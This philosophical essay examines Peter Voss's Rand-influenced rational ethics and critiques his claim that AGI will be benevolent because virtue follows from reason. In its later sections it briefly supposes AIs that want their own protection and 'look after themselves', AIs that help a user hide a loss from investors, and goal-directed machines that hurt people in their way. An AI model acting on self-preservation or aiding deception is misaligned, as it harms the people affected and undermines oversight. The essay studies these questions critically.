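# Peter Voss's rational ethics: its Objectivist and Extropian background and his case for benevolent AI

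## Voss, Objectivism and the Extropian movement

Peter Voss is an electronics engineer, software entrepreneur and AI researcher who believes that people can work out right and wrong by reason, and that a machine which reasons well will therefore tend to behave well. He spent his childhood in Germany and moved at twelve to South Africa, where he started a business software company in a garage and built it into a listed company with about 400 staff. He sold it in 1992 and moved to the United States in 1995, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Peter Voss*, an undated biography. There he founded Adaptive AI and later Aigo.ai. In the early 2000s he and two colleagues coined the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a machine able to learn and reason across most domains as people do. He says on The Troubadour Podcast's *Exploring the Future of Artificial General Intelligence with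 Peter Voss* that his interest in AI began with annoyance that software has no common sense, and crashes or does something silly when the programmer has failed to foresee a situation.

Voss's ethics draws on Objectivism and Extropianism. Objectivism is the philosophy of the Russian-born American novelist Ayn Rand, whom he discovered in the early 1990s. Extropianism is a philosophy of technological self-improvement whose followers clustered in California. Followers of both prize reason and the individual and expect great things of technology. But many Extropians doubted that reason can establish a moral code, while Voss agreed with Rand that it can.

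### Objectivism in outline

Asked to explain her philosophy while standing on one foot, Rand gave four headings: objective reality, reason, self-interest and capitalism. G. Stolyarov II repeats her answer in *The Objectivist-Extropian Synthesis*, an essay for The Rational Argumentator. Each heading builds on the one before. In her view, reality is what it is, whatever anyone believes or wishes, and reason is the only means of knowing it, so revelation, authority and feeling cannot settle what is true. She argued that each person's own life is the standard of that person's values, and that acting morally means acting in one's own long-term interest as reason identifies it, a view called rational egoism. Because people cannot think properly under threat of force, she held that a decent society forbids them to use force first and leaves them free to trade.

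Rand wanted egoists in this sense to deal with other people as traders, exchanging value for value, rather than trample on them. Later Objectivists such as David Kelley also treated benevolence as a virtue, arguing in part that politeness, respect and toleration make for better trades. Rand also counted productive work, which would include engineering, among the virtues, because it is how people adapt the world to themselves rather than adapting to it.

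### The Extropians

In 1988, the philosopher Max More and his friend T.O. Morrow published fifty copies of the first issue of *Extropy* magazine. More had an Oxford degree and a strong interest in life extension. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel tells the story in *The Extropian Creed* (2000). An email list followed in 1991, a first conference in 1994 and a website in 1996. The website soon absorbed the magazine, which by then had several thousand subscribers. Most self-described Extropians knew each other only through the email list, according to *The Politics of Transhumanism*, though small groups met in California, Boston and Washington. More was president of the Extropy Institute, the non-profit that ran the conferences.

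More set out the doctrine in a short manifesto, *The Extropian Principles*, which he revised several times. Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* dates the first version to 1990 and calls it the first fully developed philosophy of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. In version 3.0, More (1998) defined extropy as "the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality, and capacity for improvement". Extropians are people who want to increase it. Their seven principles are perpetual progress, self-transformation, practical optimism, intelligent technology, open society, self-direction and rational thinking.

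The principle of perpetual progress includes an indefinite lifespan. Practical optimism differs from faith in More's account, because people of faith wait for God or the state to improve matters, while practical optimists expect improvement from their own efforts. The 1998 document gives artificial intelligence no special attention, listing it as one of fifteen promising technologies, along with worldwide data networks and off-planet migration. Reason's *Live from Extro-5* (2001), a report from the movement's fifth conference, described the Extropians as "the ultimate in cockeyed optimists".

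### Where the two philosophies meet and part

Stolyarov wanted to show that the two are compatible, and he has a good case on technology and politics. He argues that if a person's own life is the ultimate value, then death from old age is the greatest obstacle to it, and a consistent Objectivist should want to abolish such deaths. As an example, he calculates that someone who read a book a day for a hundred years would finish 36,500 books, little more than a third of a library of 100,000. On politics, More's distrust of experts who would centrally plan an economy is compatible with Rand's defence of free markets.

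Extropianism matches Objectivism less closely on ethics. Stolyarov writes that More, like Rand, upholds selfishness, meaning that one's own life is the ultimate value, but none of the seven principles in More's 1998 summary contains that claim. More introduced them with a warning that they were not "absolute truths or universal values". He also said that Extropians should not treat any particular economic structure as an ultimate end, whereas Rand made capitalism one of the four pillars of her philosophy.

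The Extropians took pride in this openness to revision. At the first conference, More spoke on "pancritical rationalism", the idea that every belief, including one's trust in reason, should stay open to criticism, and he sat on a panel about preventing dogma. The Extropy Institute wrote on its website that the world "does not need another totalistic dogma", and in *Principles of Extropy*, More (2003) still called his list "an evolving framework". Some Objectivists also treat Rand's system as unfinished, but Rand herself meant her ethics to follow from the facts of human life, so the greater usefulness of a different framework would not be a reason to revise it.

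Goertzel describes More's creed as roughly a mix of Rand's individualism and Nietzsche's impatience with conventional morality, and reports that More once equated the ideal Extropian with the *Übermensch*, Nietzsche's higher type of human being. How deep the resemblance goes is disputed. In *Beyond Humanism*, Sorgner (2010) defends his claim of a fundamental similarity against several critics. More's emphasis also differs from Rand's, because his Extropian regards human nature as a stage to leave behind, while her hero perfects the nature he already has.

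Goertzel thought the movement's weakness was its ethics. He contrasted More's promise that the higher human "will exude benevolence" with a 1993 exchange in which the roboticist Hans Moravec, a hero of the movement, told the writer Mark Dery that the social effects of robots hardly mattered, since people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Goertzel could not reconcile the two, and found the benevolence "oddly understated". He thought the libertarian claim that unregulated technology will end up enriching everyone was wrong but arguable, and it bothered him that Extropians paid so little attention to it. In his view, they had decided that morals are products of biology and culture, and so turned to knowledge and power, which looked less arbitrary.

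Goertzel's evidence is thin. He concedes that Moravec was playing devil's advocate, and his other main example is a friend, the computer scientist Sasha Chislenko, who said half in jest that people who could not pay for air should suffocate, but was always kind in person. More's principles do mention benevolence, as one basis of good relationships. They also trace hostility and domination to urges left over from evolution, which people can rise above through self-awareness and understanding. The 1998 text comes no closer than this to suggesting that clearer minds behave better. These points take up only a few lines in a long document about self-improvement, so "understated" seems fair.

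### What Voss took from Rand

Voss described Rand's influence on him in a 2005 interview with The Atlasphere, a networking and dating site for fans of her novels (Reason, *Dating in the Atlasphere*). He had discovered her relatively late in life, about twelve years earlier, which would be around 1993, after he sold his company and before he left for America. He said it felt like "coming home". Her philosophy had helped him sort out his personal values and goals and had strengthened his business ethics. He gave even more credit to her theory of knowledge, which had inspired crucial parts of his theory of intelligence, and singled out her account of concepts and context.

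Voss had one large reservation, about Rand's view that a person's choices have no antecedent causes. A computer is a deterministic machine, so if rational thought requires uncaused choice, no computer will ever think as people do. Voss said he had spent several months, some years earlier, developing and writing up a way around this problem. The result is probably his essay "The Nature of Freewill", though he did not name it in that answer.

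The reservation matters for Voss's ethics as well as his engineering. In a passage that Stolyarov quotes, Rand says that man must hold his life as a value, and discover and practise his virtues, "by choice". Stolyarov relies on this when he defends life extension against Objectivists who think mortality is part of human nature. He replies that Rand included only reason and volition in human nature, and that an enhanced human would keep both. This reply works for enhanced humans but not for machines, because it depends on Rand's doctrine of volition, which Voss had to change before a machine could qualify as rational. To apply Rand's ethics to an AGI, Voss needs an account of choice under which a deterministic system can still choose its values.

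The Lifeboat Foundation accurately describes Voss as "mainly sympathetic" to Objectivism. The Atlas Society, an Objectivist organisation, has an author page for him, *Peter Voss*, but it lists no articles and so adds little. His interest in Objectivism has lasted. Rand was among the topics of his interview with the podcaster Nikola Danaylov (*Peter Voss*, 2014). An undated episode of The Troubadour Podcast opens with a clip in which a speaker predicts that an AGI would arrive at "very much objectivist principles" without Rand's help. The transcript doesn't name the speaker, but it is almost certainly Voss, because the host responds with disbelief.

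Critics of transhumanism have pointed to this background. In an online argument in 2007, one participant quoted the Atlasphere interview as a sign of how much Objectivism and science fiction pervade and distort the way enthusiasts talk about AI. His opponent agreed that followers of Rand were common in those circles and thought Voss's Objectivism silly, but he wanted to argue about the claims themselves. He took advanced AI seriously without sharing the ideology. His reasoning was sound, because where a belief came from does not settle whether it is true. The history is still useful for identifying premises that Voss may have taken from Rand without giving his own defence of them. These are most likely to be in his ethics, since he kept Rand's ethics but rebuilt her theory of free will.

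### Voss among the Extropians

Voss's ties to the Extropians are well documented from 1996 onwards. That September, in *EXI seminars in LA*, he announced two seminars held by the Extropy Institute with the Institute for Optimal Living. The latter was presumably his own, since "Optimal Living" is his name for the aim of his ethics, a life as long and as good as possible. Voss was to speak first, at a library in Venice, California, on "Personal Rational Ethics". He promised practical examples, advice on how to "re-program yourself" and a warning about common moral beliefs that may be hazardous to health. Max More was to follow a week later with a day on "Dynamic Optimism".

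At the 1997 conference, Voss sat on two panels, one about investing and one about whether AI would arrive gradually or suddenly. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, was also on the AI panel. The Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits* also lists Voss on a panel called "Convergent or Divergent Super-Intelligence", with More and two others. It lists this panel under both 1999 and 2001, but 2001 is more likely because the 1999 meeting was about biotechnology. The 2001 programme had a separate session on "Ensuring Friendly Super-Intelligence", whose speakers included Eliezer Yudkowsky but not Voss.

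In July 2004 Voss was still posting to the Institute's Los Angeles mailing list. In *This Friday* (Voss, 2004), he forwarded a notice of his own talk on AGI. The notice introduced him as active in futurism, free-market ideas and extreme life extension. He also wrote essays for this audience. The Lifeboat Foundation lists one, "Extropy NOW!", and says that Extropianism "best embodies" his quest to improve life and overcome limits. Nanotechnology Now's directory *Extropian sites* lists another, "Ethics for Transhumans". These sources show that he was a regular speaker and contributor, but not that he held office in the Institute.

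Voss brought to the movement an ethics that many of its members did not share. On 22 September 1996, the day after the date of his seminar, someone on the Extropian list asked why Objectivists hate libertarians more than communists. In *Re: objectivists hate libertariens*, Voss explained the official Objectivist complaint that libertarians defend freedom while ignoring the philosophy that justifies it, including a rational ethics. He agreed with the complaint completely, but he thought libertarians were mistaken but not evil. He called the hatred an irrational over-reaction to people whom Objectivists regarded as traitors.

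Other Extropians were sceptical of the doctrine. Romana Machado, who had spoken at the first conference, doubted that anyone could develop a universal "rational ethic", because the universe is too complex. In 1998 Daniel Fabulich told the list that there was "no specific extropian answer" to the problem of ethics (quoted in Moss, *Re: Ethics*, 1998). He said that a rule of always maximising extropy would require people to kill and torture for a marginal gain. In a 1997 message, *Re: "Morality?"*, More took a view nearer to Voss's. He thought that encouraging rationality in general would probably produce more results than arguing for particular moral views. His argument was practical, though, and left open whether a moral code can be proved.

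Eugene Leitl disagreed most sharply, answering Voss's message within a day. Leitl (1996) wrote that reason is valuable only as an instrument for getting what people want, and that what they want is a product of genetic and cultural history. He saw ethics as cooperation that had emerged under evolutionary pressure. If Leitl was right, a flawless reasoner could serve almost any goal. Nick Bostrom, whom *A double feature on the Extropians* describes as a prominent Extropian, later coined the term "orthogonality thesis" for a closely related claim about intelligence and goals.

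## A moral code derived from reason

Voss's central ethical claim, which Leitl had denied, is that people can use reason to work out what to value as well as how to get it. He argued for this in the essay "True Morality: Rational Principles for Optimal Living" and wrote a companion piece, "De-scription versus Pre-scription — and other Ethical Confusions" (full title from Podbean's *About Peter Voss*). Web searches turn up no copy of either, though an archived one may exist, so readers have to infer much of his reasoning from a biography, a lecture and a few messages and interviews.

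### Optimal Living and the virtues

The aim of Voss's ethics is Optimal Living, which the Lifeboat Foundation defines as "maximizing both the quantity & quality of life". By quality he means physical, financial, cognitive and emotional health. Emotional health includes passions, meaningful relationships and the appreciation of art. To increase quantity, he looks to longevity research, calorie restriction and cryonics, the freezing of people at death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. He thinks both quantity and quality depend mainly on personal responsibility and skill in acquiring knowledge. The definition doesn't specify whose life a person should maximise, but Rand's influence on Voss and his emphasis on personal responsibility suggest that he means each person's own.

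His clearest remark about virtue comes from a lecture on AGI. Voss (2006) told his audience that he had once spent quite a bit of time wondering whether one could devise a moral system based on rationality. He now thought that "many virtues such as honesty and integrity are just a by-product of rationality". Then he moved straight on to legal questions. (He cited "True Morality" among his references, where Voss appears to have fallen victim to a misprint. The title came out as "True Mortality", which is unlucky for an advocate of life extension.)

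Just before that remark, he had given an example of reason improving conduct. People do irrational things that their genes make them do, he said, such as losing their temper, and a wise adviser could ask them at the right moment whether this was really a smart thing to do. In this example, bad conduct is a failure of foresight. Honesty presumably works the same way, and people who look far enough ahead will see that lying does them more harm than good.

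Suppose a trader is selling a used generator with a hairline crack that the buyer won't notice. Hiding the crack would earn him an extra $5,000. If the buyer found out, refunds and lost customers would cost him $200,000. On money alone, the lie pays only if the chance of exposure is below 2.5%. The trader puts it at 1%, so he expects to gain $3,000 on average. But people are bad at judging risks they would like to take. If the true chance is 5%, he loses $5,000 on average each time he tells such a lie, while believing he is making money.

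Even if the buyer never finds out, Voss would probably still think the lie harms the trader, though this is an inference from what Voss includes in a good life. The trader has to remember what he said and keep his paperwork and staff consistent with it. He has a motive not to look too closely at cracks in generators, which is bad for anyone who wants to acquire knowledge. He will lie more easily next time. If he and the buyer become friends, he will have something to hide from a friend. Voss's hopes for longevity also matter, because someone who expects to live for centuries has more years in which the truth could come out and more future business to lose.

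### Rand's argument, step by step

Rand gave a fuller argument of this kind in her essay "The Objectivist Ethics". *Is Life the Ultimate Value* (Moen, 2012) reconstructs it with long quotations. Before asking which values people should hold, Rand asks why they need values at all. Her answer has five steps.

1. A value is "that which one acts to gain and/or keep". When a cat chases a mouse, catching the mouse is a value for the cat, and escaping is a value for the mouse. Nothing is good in itself, apart from someone it is good for.
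2. Only living things have values, because only they face the alternative of existing or ceasing to exist. (Rand's illustration is an imaginary indestructible robot, which would have nothing to gain or lose.)
3. Every chain of values has to end somewhere. People want money for food and food for health, and if nothing were an end in itself they would have no reason to want any of it. Rand says that this end is life. Living things have to pursue values in order to stay alive, and pursuing them is also what being alive consists of.
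4. An animal's senses and instincts give it an automatic code of values. Human beings have no such code. They have to discover what sustains them, they can get it wrong, and they can even pursue their own harm. Reason is their means of survival.
5. Reason does not run automatically either, so people have to choose to think. Rationality is therefore the chief virtue, and honesty, integrity and the rest are ways of practising it.

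Moen explains that, on Rand's view, talking of values without lives is like talking of libraries without books, because the word "values" gets its meaning from life.

Rand also claimed that the interests of rational people do not conflict. Two applicants for one job look like a counterexample. She replied that neither is entitled to the job, and that both depend on an economy in which employers may choose the person they think best. The loser's long-term interest lies in keeping that economy, and a rational person doesn't want what he has not earned. This is a good answer for jobs, because the loser can apply for others, but a poor one for two patients who need the same donated liver. The patient who doesn't get it will die, and if his own life is his standard of value, a fair system doesn't compensate him for losing it.

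David Kelley went further and argued that self-interest supports active goodwill. Most of what people value, from work to love, comes through other people, nearly all of whom were once strangers. Someone who treats strangers as likely partners will find more friends and customers than someone who waits for them to prove their worth. He counted civility, sensitivity and generosity as parts of benevolence, and saw generosity as a kind of investment, in which a person gives up a little for an uncertain return.

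### How much of this Voss shares

Voss shares Rand's conclusions that reason can establish a moral code and that virtues come from rationality. The two virtues he names, honesty and integrity, are both on her list. His 1996 message to the Extropians shows that he also shares her view that political freedom needs a moral defence. The name of his ethics may come from Rand too. Her essay "Causality versus Duty" says that "a rational ethics" will show people who have decided to live which principles to act on (quoted in Cato Unbound's *Instrumentalist Egoism*, 2010).

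The remaining similarities to Rand are only parallels. Optimal Living resembles her standard of value, but in his known remarks Voss does not derive value from the alternative of life or death, as she does. There is also no record of him endorsing the harmony of interests. He was still discussing rational ethics in a second interview, Danaylov (2014), *Peter Voss [Part 2]*, where he also discussed whether higher intelligence can make people moral.

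Voss's temperament seems closer to Kelley's than to the stricter Objectivists'. In *The Contested Legacy of Ayn Rand*, Kelley regrets the movement's growing antipathy to libertarians and cites Peter Schwartz's essay "Libertarianism: The Perversion of Liberty" as his example. Voss had named the same essay in 1996 when he called the hatred of libertarians irrational. But there is no sign that he took his ideas about benevolence from Kelley.

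### From facts to obligations

Rand tries to derive advice on how to live from facts about organisms. David Hume complained in the eighteenth century that moral writers move from "is" to "ought" without explaining how, and critics have made the same complaint about Rand. In *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"*, the philosopher Michael Huemer breaks her essay into numbered premises and marks the ones she leaves unstated. One of these is that everyone should always do whatever promotes what is valuable for himself. This premise is egoism, which is what Rand wants to prove, but without it the fact that living things try to stay alive doesn't oblige anyone to do anything.

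Objectivists reply that Rand's "musts" apply only if a person wants to live, much as a doctor's instructions for saving a leg apply only if the patient wants to keep it. On their reading, she never meant to find an "ought" that binds people whatever they want. In *Loving Life*, a popular statement of the Objectivist position, Biddle (2020) presents morality as a matter of "the factual requirements of human life and happiness", which people discover by studying cause and effect.

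This closes the gap, but the code applies only to people who have chosen to live. Rand says that "nature will take its course" with anyone who has not. Moen calls this the problem of subjectivity. Rand wants an ethics that is objective and binding, but it depends on a choice that people make before they have any reason to make it. Moen examines four attempts to solve the problem, by Douglas Rasmussen, Nathaniel Branden, Irfan Khawaja and Allan Gotthelf, and finds them all unsatisfactory.

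Voss may be able to accept the limitation more easily than Rand. His subtitle is about principles *for* Optimal Living, and he can address them to people who already want a long and good life, as nearly everyone does. But that would concede most of Leitl's point, because people would be using reason to work out how to reach a goal they already have, and someone with a quite different goal would be making no mistake.

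"De-scription versus Pre-scription" probably addressed the relation between "is" and "ought", since description and prescription are other names for them. The title fits two opposite arguments. Voss may have thought that philosophers were confused to see a gap between the two, or that people like Leitl mistook a description of how morals evolved for guidance on how to act.

### Life or happiness

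People who do choose to live can still doubt that life is their ultimate value. Huemer identifies another unstated premise, that its own life is the only thing a living thing pursues for its own sake. This is biologically false, since Pacific salmon die after spawning and a worker honeybee usually dies when it stings a mammal. An Objectivist can fairly answer that human beings, unlike salmon, have to choose their ends, but then the behaviour of cats and mice is no longer evidence about which end a human being should choose.

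Moen offers a repair that separates two meanings of "life is the ultimate value". It can mean that life is what all valuing is ultimately for, which he rejects because he thinks valuing is ultimately for happiness. It can also mean that life is the right standard to reason by, which he accepts. On this second reading, a person asks what her life requires because she wants to be happy, much as a navigator steers by a star without wanting to reach it. Moen suspects that Rand may have held this view herself, since she distinguished an "ultimate purpose" from a "standard of value". Objectivists who read her this way can say that the objection attacks a position she never took. The *Instrumentalist Egoism* post reads her more literally, noting that in "Causality versus Duty" the alternative to living is dying, which suggests that by "life" she meant survival and not flourishing.

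The dispute matters for Voss because he wants to maximise both the length and the quality of life, which usually requires deciding how much of one to give up for the other. Take calorie restriction, one of his own interests. Suppose that a man who eats as he likes will live 75 years at a quality of 0.8, on a scale where 1 is a perfect year, and that a strict diet would give him 90 years at 0.6. Multiplying length by quality gives 60 for the ordinary life and 54 for the diet, so he should eat as he likes, unless survival is what counts. He can work out these totals by reason, but reason can't establish whether multiplying is the right way to combine length and quality. Voss's short definition of Optimal Living doesn't contain an answer, though he may have had one in "True Morality".

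### When cheating is safe

The trader's lie was a bad bet because he might have been caught. Suppose instead that the buyer is about to strip the generator for parts and emigrate. The trader knows that there is almost no chance of exposure and that nobody will suffer an accident. Why shouldn't he take the $5,000? Hume raised the same problem with his "sensible knave", who generally keeps the rules but breaks them when it is safe.

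The Extropians argued about this on their mailing list. In June 1998 Fabulich wrote that a simple egoist would steal without hesitation to save his own life, while an Objectivist would do anything except steal to save hers. The Objectivist started from the premise that the right action is the rational one, meaning the one that serves her life, but arrived at a rule that could lead to her death. Fabulich also objected to simple egoism, because everyone would be worse off if everyone practised it. He ended up favouring utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most happiness for all.

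Another member of the list suggested that a self-interested egoist steals only when it benefits him in the long term. Ashish Gulhati, who signed his messages with a line from Rand, answered that such a person was "a pragmatist, not a rational egoist". He said that there had never been a happy thief, and recommended *Crime and Punishment*. His claim is about psychology, and a novel is weak evidence for it. Raskolnikov is also tormented after a double murder, while a trader who once kept quiet about a crack might feel no guilt.

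One better Objectivist reply is that people need principles because they cannot calculate the consequences of each act. The trader who put the risk at 1% when it was 5% would have done better with a flat rule against lying. So would most people, given how often they fool themselves about what they can get away with. But the rule's benefit comes from the errors it prevents. The better someone is at judging risks, the less she gains from it, and she gains nothing in a case where she is rightly certain.

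Rand would say that the $5,000 is not a value, because the trader has not earned it. In her view, a liar depends on other people's ignorance when he should depend on his own grasp of reality. This is partly true of a career fraudster, who organises his whole life around what his victims must not find out. It is much less plausible for one lie to a man who has left the country. And if Rand insists that unearned money can never serve anyone's interest, she has made honesty part of the definition of self-interest, so she can no longer claim to have derived honesty from it.

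The only remaining harm is to the trader's own habits, friendships and clear thinking. That harm may well outweigh a small gain, but it is not guaranteed to outweigh a large one.

### Harming, trading and caring

An argument from self-interest supports refraining from harm more strongly than it supports trading fairly with others or caring about them. Victims or their relatives may retaliate or sue, and almost everyone does better in a peaceful society than in a violent one. This holds as long as the victims, or someone on their side, can impose serious consequences on those who harm them.

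Self-interest supports fair trade only if the buyer can find out that he was cheated and the trader wants his business or recommendation again. Honesty is very often profitable where people deal with each other repeatedly and gossip freely. But self-interest gives the trader little reason to be honest with the emigrating buyer, who won't be around to buy from him again or recommend him to others.

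Caring is harder still, because it means wanting things to go well for other people for their own sake. In 1996 someone on the Extropian list asked why libertarians feel a need to present empathy as selfish when it is plainly concern for others. Lee Daniel Crocker (1996) defended the practice as a deliberate provocation against the cult of self-sacrifice, and asked how anyone can love life without loving their own most. But someone can love her own life most and still care about others, and the original questioner never denied this.

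Voss's ethics gives people a reason to care about some others. He counts meaningful relationships as part of the quality of life, and someone who keeps track of what she gets back from her friends is a poor friend. An egoist who wants friendship therefore does best to become someone who really cares about her friends, even though she will then sometimes do more for them than they do for her.

The argument applies less easily to strangers. Kelley's investment argument gives people a sound reason to be courteous to strangers and to help them with small things, because they usually can't tell in advance which strangers will turn out to matter. But a traveller who comes across a dying beggar in a town he will never revisit can tell that he has nothing to gain from stopping. If he does stop, it will be out of sympathy he already had.

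## From rational ethics to a benevolent machine

Voss connected his ethics to his expectations about machines in a lecture on 10 December 2005 at the first Colloquium on the Law of Transhuman Persons in Melbourne Beach, Florida. Its host, the satellite entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt, had modelled the colloquium on the meetings about the law of outer space that began in 1958. A version of the lecture appeared the next year in the first issue of *The Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (Rothblatt, Dedon and colleagues, 2006).

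Late in the lecture, Voss said that his earlier attempt to devise a moral system based on rationality "underpins" some of his reasons for believing that an AGI "will inherently have many of the moral virtues that rationality brings with it". His remark that honesty and integrity are by-products of rationality follows directly, so he meant it to cover machines as well as people. He didn't argue for it any further. Voss (2006) had warned at the start that he had no room to support his controversial statements, and he referred readers to his essays.

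A lot depended on the claim, because he expected little help from the law. He thought that AGI would arrive within three to six years, that it would then pass human ability in a matter of months, and that neither legislators nor society could adapt in time. (The forecast was wrong. He was still working towards AGI after ChatGPT came out.)

### The argument for a benign AGI

Voss made the relevant remarks in different parts of the lecture and never set them out as a single argument. Put in order, they come to this:

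1. Virtues such as honesty and integrity follow from rationality.
2. An AGI will reason better than people do, and will think through the consequences of its actions, and of theirs, more fully.
3. It will lack the survival instincts that evolution gave to human beings, which often spoil their conduct.
4. It is unlikely to want life, liberty or power for itself, or to have any agenda that nobody gave it.
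5. So it will be benign, unless somebody designs it to do harm.

There are really two arguments here. One is that an AGI will be good because it reasons well, and the other is that it will be harmless because it wants nothing for itself. The argument about wants doesn't need Voss's ethics at all. A pocket calculator has no lust for power either, and nobody calls it virtuous. If Voss is right about what an AGI will want, it won't set out to hurt anyone, but benevolence is active goodwill, and for that he needs the argument from rationality. (The printed lecture does contain the words "Their best hope to protect and improve the human condition", as if the machines were doing the hoping. This is almost certainly a slip for "They are our best hope", since the next sentence recommends AGI as the fastest way to do both.)

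Voss was also less certain than the numbered version suggests. He once said only that an AGI with a mind of its own "may well be benign, rational, and moral". Elsewhere he said there was little evidence that AGI would be detrimental by itself. Nobody had built an AGI in 2005, so there was little evidence of any kind about how one would behave.

Voss added that it would make a big difference whether his own company or the military built the first AGI. A machine designed to kill the enemy would presumably have a different psychology from one designed to help people in their daily lives. This concedes a great deal, because if good reasoning were enough to produce virtue, the military's AGI should reach the same virtues as the company's. Voss could answer that killing is sometimes right. Earlier in the lecture he had said that intelligent people who learn never to hurt anyone understand that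 the rule has an exception when someone attacks them. But a virtuous military AGI would then fight only in justified wars, and Voss would have no reason to worry about who built it.

His other qualification concerns machines that are purely tools. He said a tool is only as moral as the person using it, and he found this prospect much more frightening than a machine with a mind of its own. That fear is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with his view that an AGI will have a mind of its own and no agenda. If a finance director asked a machine to hide a loss from investors, a mere tool would hide it. An AGI that thought for itself could point out that the auditors would probably find the loss and that the director might go to prison. But if he replied that he was leaving for a country with no extradition treaty, the AGI would need some further reason to refuse, and it would have none if it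 wanted only what its user wanted.

The premise about instincts is plausible for rage and jealousy, but human kindness evolved too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke at the same colloquium on the same day. Yudkowsky (2006) listed mourning, promises and trying to heal the sick among the traits that anthropologists find in every known culture. He said that natural selection had needed millions of generations to produce each human emotion and instinct, and that "An amoeba does not love its children". A machine without that history would presumably lack sympathy as well as rage, unless its designers put sympathy in. Voss's AGI would then come across the dying beggar without the sympathy that might make a traveller stop.

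Voss predicted that an AGI would be extremely naïve in some ways, because it wouldn't go to kindergarten, play with friends or have its dog die. He seems to have regarded this as a gap in its experience that had no bearing on its morals. But playing with friends is one of the main ways children learn that other people mind being cheated.

### The machine as moral adviser

Voss also claimed that AGI would make people more moral. He did not distinguish this from his claim that AGI itself would be moral, but the two are separate. A machine could give excellent moral advice without having any virtues of its own, and people might ignore the advice of a virtuous one.

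Voss expected the improvement to be gradual. People would each have a personal AGI that gathered information for them, knew their deepest secrets and served as assistant, friend and oracle. It would help them think through the likely results of their choices, which he thought was often enough to make people choose better. Because the advice was good, they would rely on it more and more, until they could no longer tell the machine's decisions from their own. By then they would have absorbed its rationality. He believed that everyone ultimately wants people to be happy and live good lives, and that wars and smaller conflicts come from short-term decisions that defeat this aim. He also thought prosperity would help, and called it well demonstrated that societies tend to become more benevolent as they grow richer, though he cited no evidence.

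Voss's one doubt was whether AGIs would be "moral amplifiers", making good people better and bad people worse. He admitted that he hadn't explored the matter much, but he had a strong sense that they would make people more rational and more moral.

The trader with the cracked generator shows why this is a good question. He underestimated the risk of being caught, so a lie that would hurt him looked profitable. An adviser who corrected his estimate would give him a reason to tell the truth. But the same adviser could tell him how to word the invoice and which buyer to approach, making the risk as low as he had thought and the lie profitable. Both kinds of advice require the same skill, foresight, and which kind the adviser gives depends on what the trader asks for.

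Voss's answer has to be that the trader, deep down, wants people to be happy and live good lives. Most people want this in a general way, but they want it more for some people than for others. A warlord can sincerely want a good life for his own children, and better foresight would make him more successful as a warlord.

Voss also recommended James Halperin's novel *The Truth Machine*, which, as he described it, is about a society in which technology has made lying abnormal. Such technology would put the trader's chance of exposure close to 100%, and he would certainly become honest without having to become any more rational. The novel therefore makes a better case for lie detection than for the idea that honesty is a by-product of reason.

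### After 2005

Voss kept returning to these ideas. In April 2014 he discussed AGI's motivation, friendly AI, the link between intelligence and morality, and James Barrat's book on the dangers of AI, *Our Final Invention*, with Danaylov (2014) in *Peter Voss on AI*, an interview subtitled "Having more intelligence will be good for mankind!" A month later, Danaylov brought him back to discuss, among other things, "if and how higher intelligence can make us moral", which is the claim about advice. The published summaries list the topics but not his answers, so they show what interested him but not how he had refined the argument. The Lifeboat Foundation also lists an article called "Improved Intelligence Yields Improved Morality", a title that would suit either claim, since the morality could be the machine's or its user's.

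In an interview after the release of ChatGPT, Voss gave more detail to Camille Morhardt, who hosts a podcast for Intel. He said that many of the problems with technology arise because it isn't intelligent enough, and that more intelligence would make AI safer. He wasn't very concerned about direct risk from AI. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe the idea that greater intelligence brings greater morality as an "unspoken assumption", but Voss states it openly.

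The interview also contains a condition that the lecture lacked. Voss told Morhardt that people are not particularly good at rational thinking, which he called an evolutionary afterthought. He said an AI could be much more rational, but only if its teachers trained it to think critically and avoid logical fallacies. If virtue is a by-product of rationality, an AI trained this way would not need separate training in ethics.

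In 2005 he had expected wealth to make people kinder, but he had since become a little more cautious. He now compared the abundance that AGI would bring to winning the lottery, and noted that many winners cope badly. His remedy was again the personal AGI, this time as a psychologist. He also insisted that people should own their assistants, which would serve "your agenda" and not that of some mega corporation. Ownership matters if, as he had predicted, people eventually mistake the machine's decisions for their own, because a company that controlled the machine would then control them. Ownership guards against this, but it doesn't stop users from harming other people with their assistants.

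### Rand's indestructible robot

The example Rand used to illustrate her derivation of value from life causes trouble for Voss, although her ethics seems the natural place to find the argument he had no room for. Rand (1964) asked her audience to imagine "an immortal, indestructible robot", which moves and acts but which nothing can change, damage or destroy. She concluded, "It could have no interests and no goals."

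Unlike Rand's indestructible robot, Voss's AGI could be destroyed. But he doubted that it would "genuinely want life, power, and protection", because he thought such desires come from evolution. If he is right, its destruction would be no loss to the machine, which leaves it in much the same position as Rand's robot.

For Rand, a person has reason to be honest because his life depends on his grasp of reality and on trade with others. An AGI that wants nothing for itself could agree that this argument applies to humans, yet find in it no reason to be honest itself. Voss's claim that virtue follows from rationality therefore conflicts with his claim that the machine will have no desires of its own, at least if he relies on Rand's argument to connect virtue with reason.

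The Atlas Society's *Immortality and Value* offers an Objectivist reply. It points out that Rand used immortals sparingly, to clarify what it is to be alive, and that philosophers needn't worry about every scenario someone can imagine. That is fair for indestructible robots, but a machine that doesn't mind ceasing to exist is much less fanciful, and Voss was predicting one within six years.

Kinsella (2010), in *Rand's Immortal Robot and "Values"*, distinguishes being immortal from knowing that one is. An indestructible robot that believed it could be destroyed might guard itself carefully. Voss's AGI, by contrast, would know that it could cease to exist and not care. Each machine's behavior depends on what it believes and wants, and hardly at all on whether it can die.

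Rand's robot also doesn't show that a machine without values would be safe. A post on an Objectivist forum, *Is Artificial Intelligence (AI) Different From Ayn Rand’s Immortal Robot?*, raised the possibility that such a machine couldn't be hostile because it would have no goals, and got no reply. But a machine can steer towards a result without having any stake in it, and people who are in the way can get hurt. IBM's Deep Blue had no life to lose and no values in Rand's sense, yet it beat the world chess champion.

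If an AGI did come to value its own existence, Rand's argument would begin to apply, but it would give the machine a reason to deal fairly only with those who could help or harm it. Voss reassured an audience interested in the legal rights of machines that AGIs which wanted protection would be "quite capable of looking after themselves", but this is less reassuring for anyone who has to live alongside such machines.

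### Other sources of value

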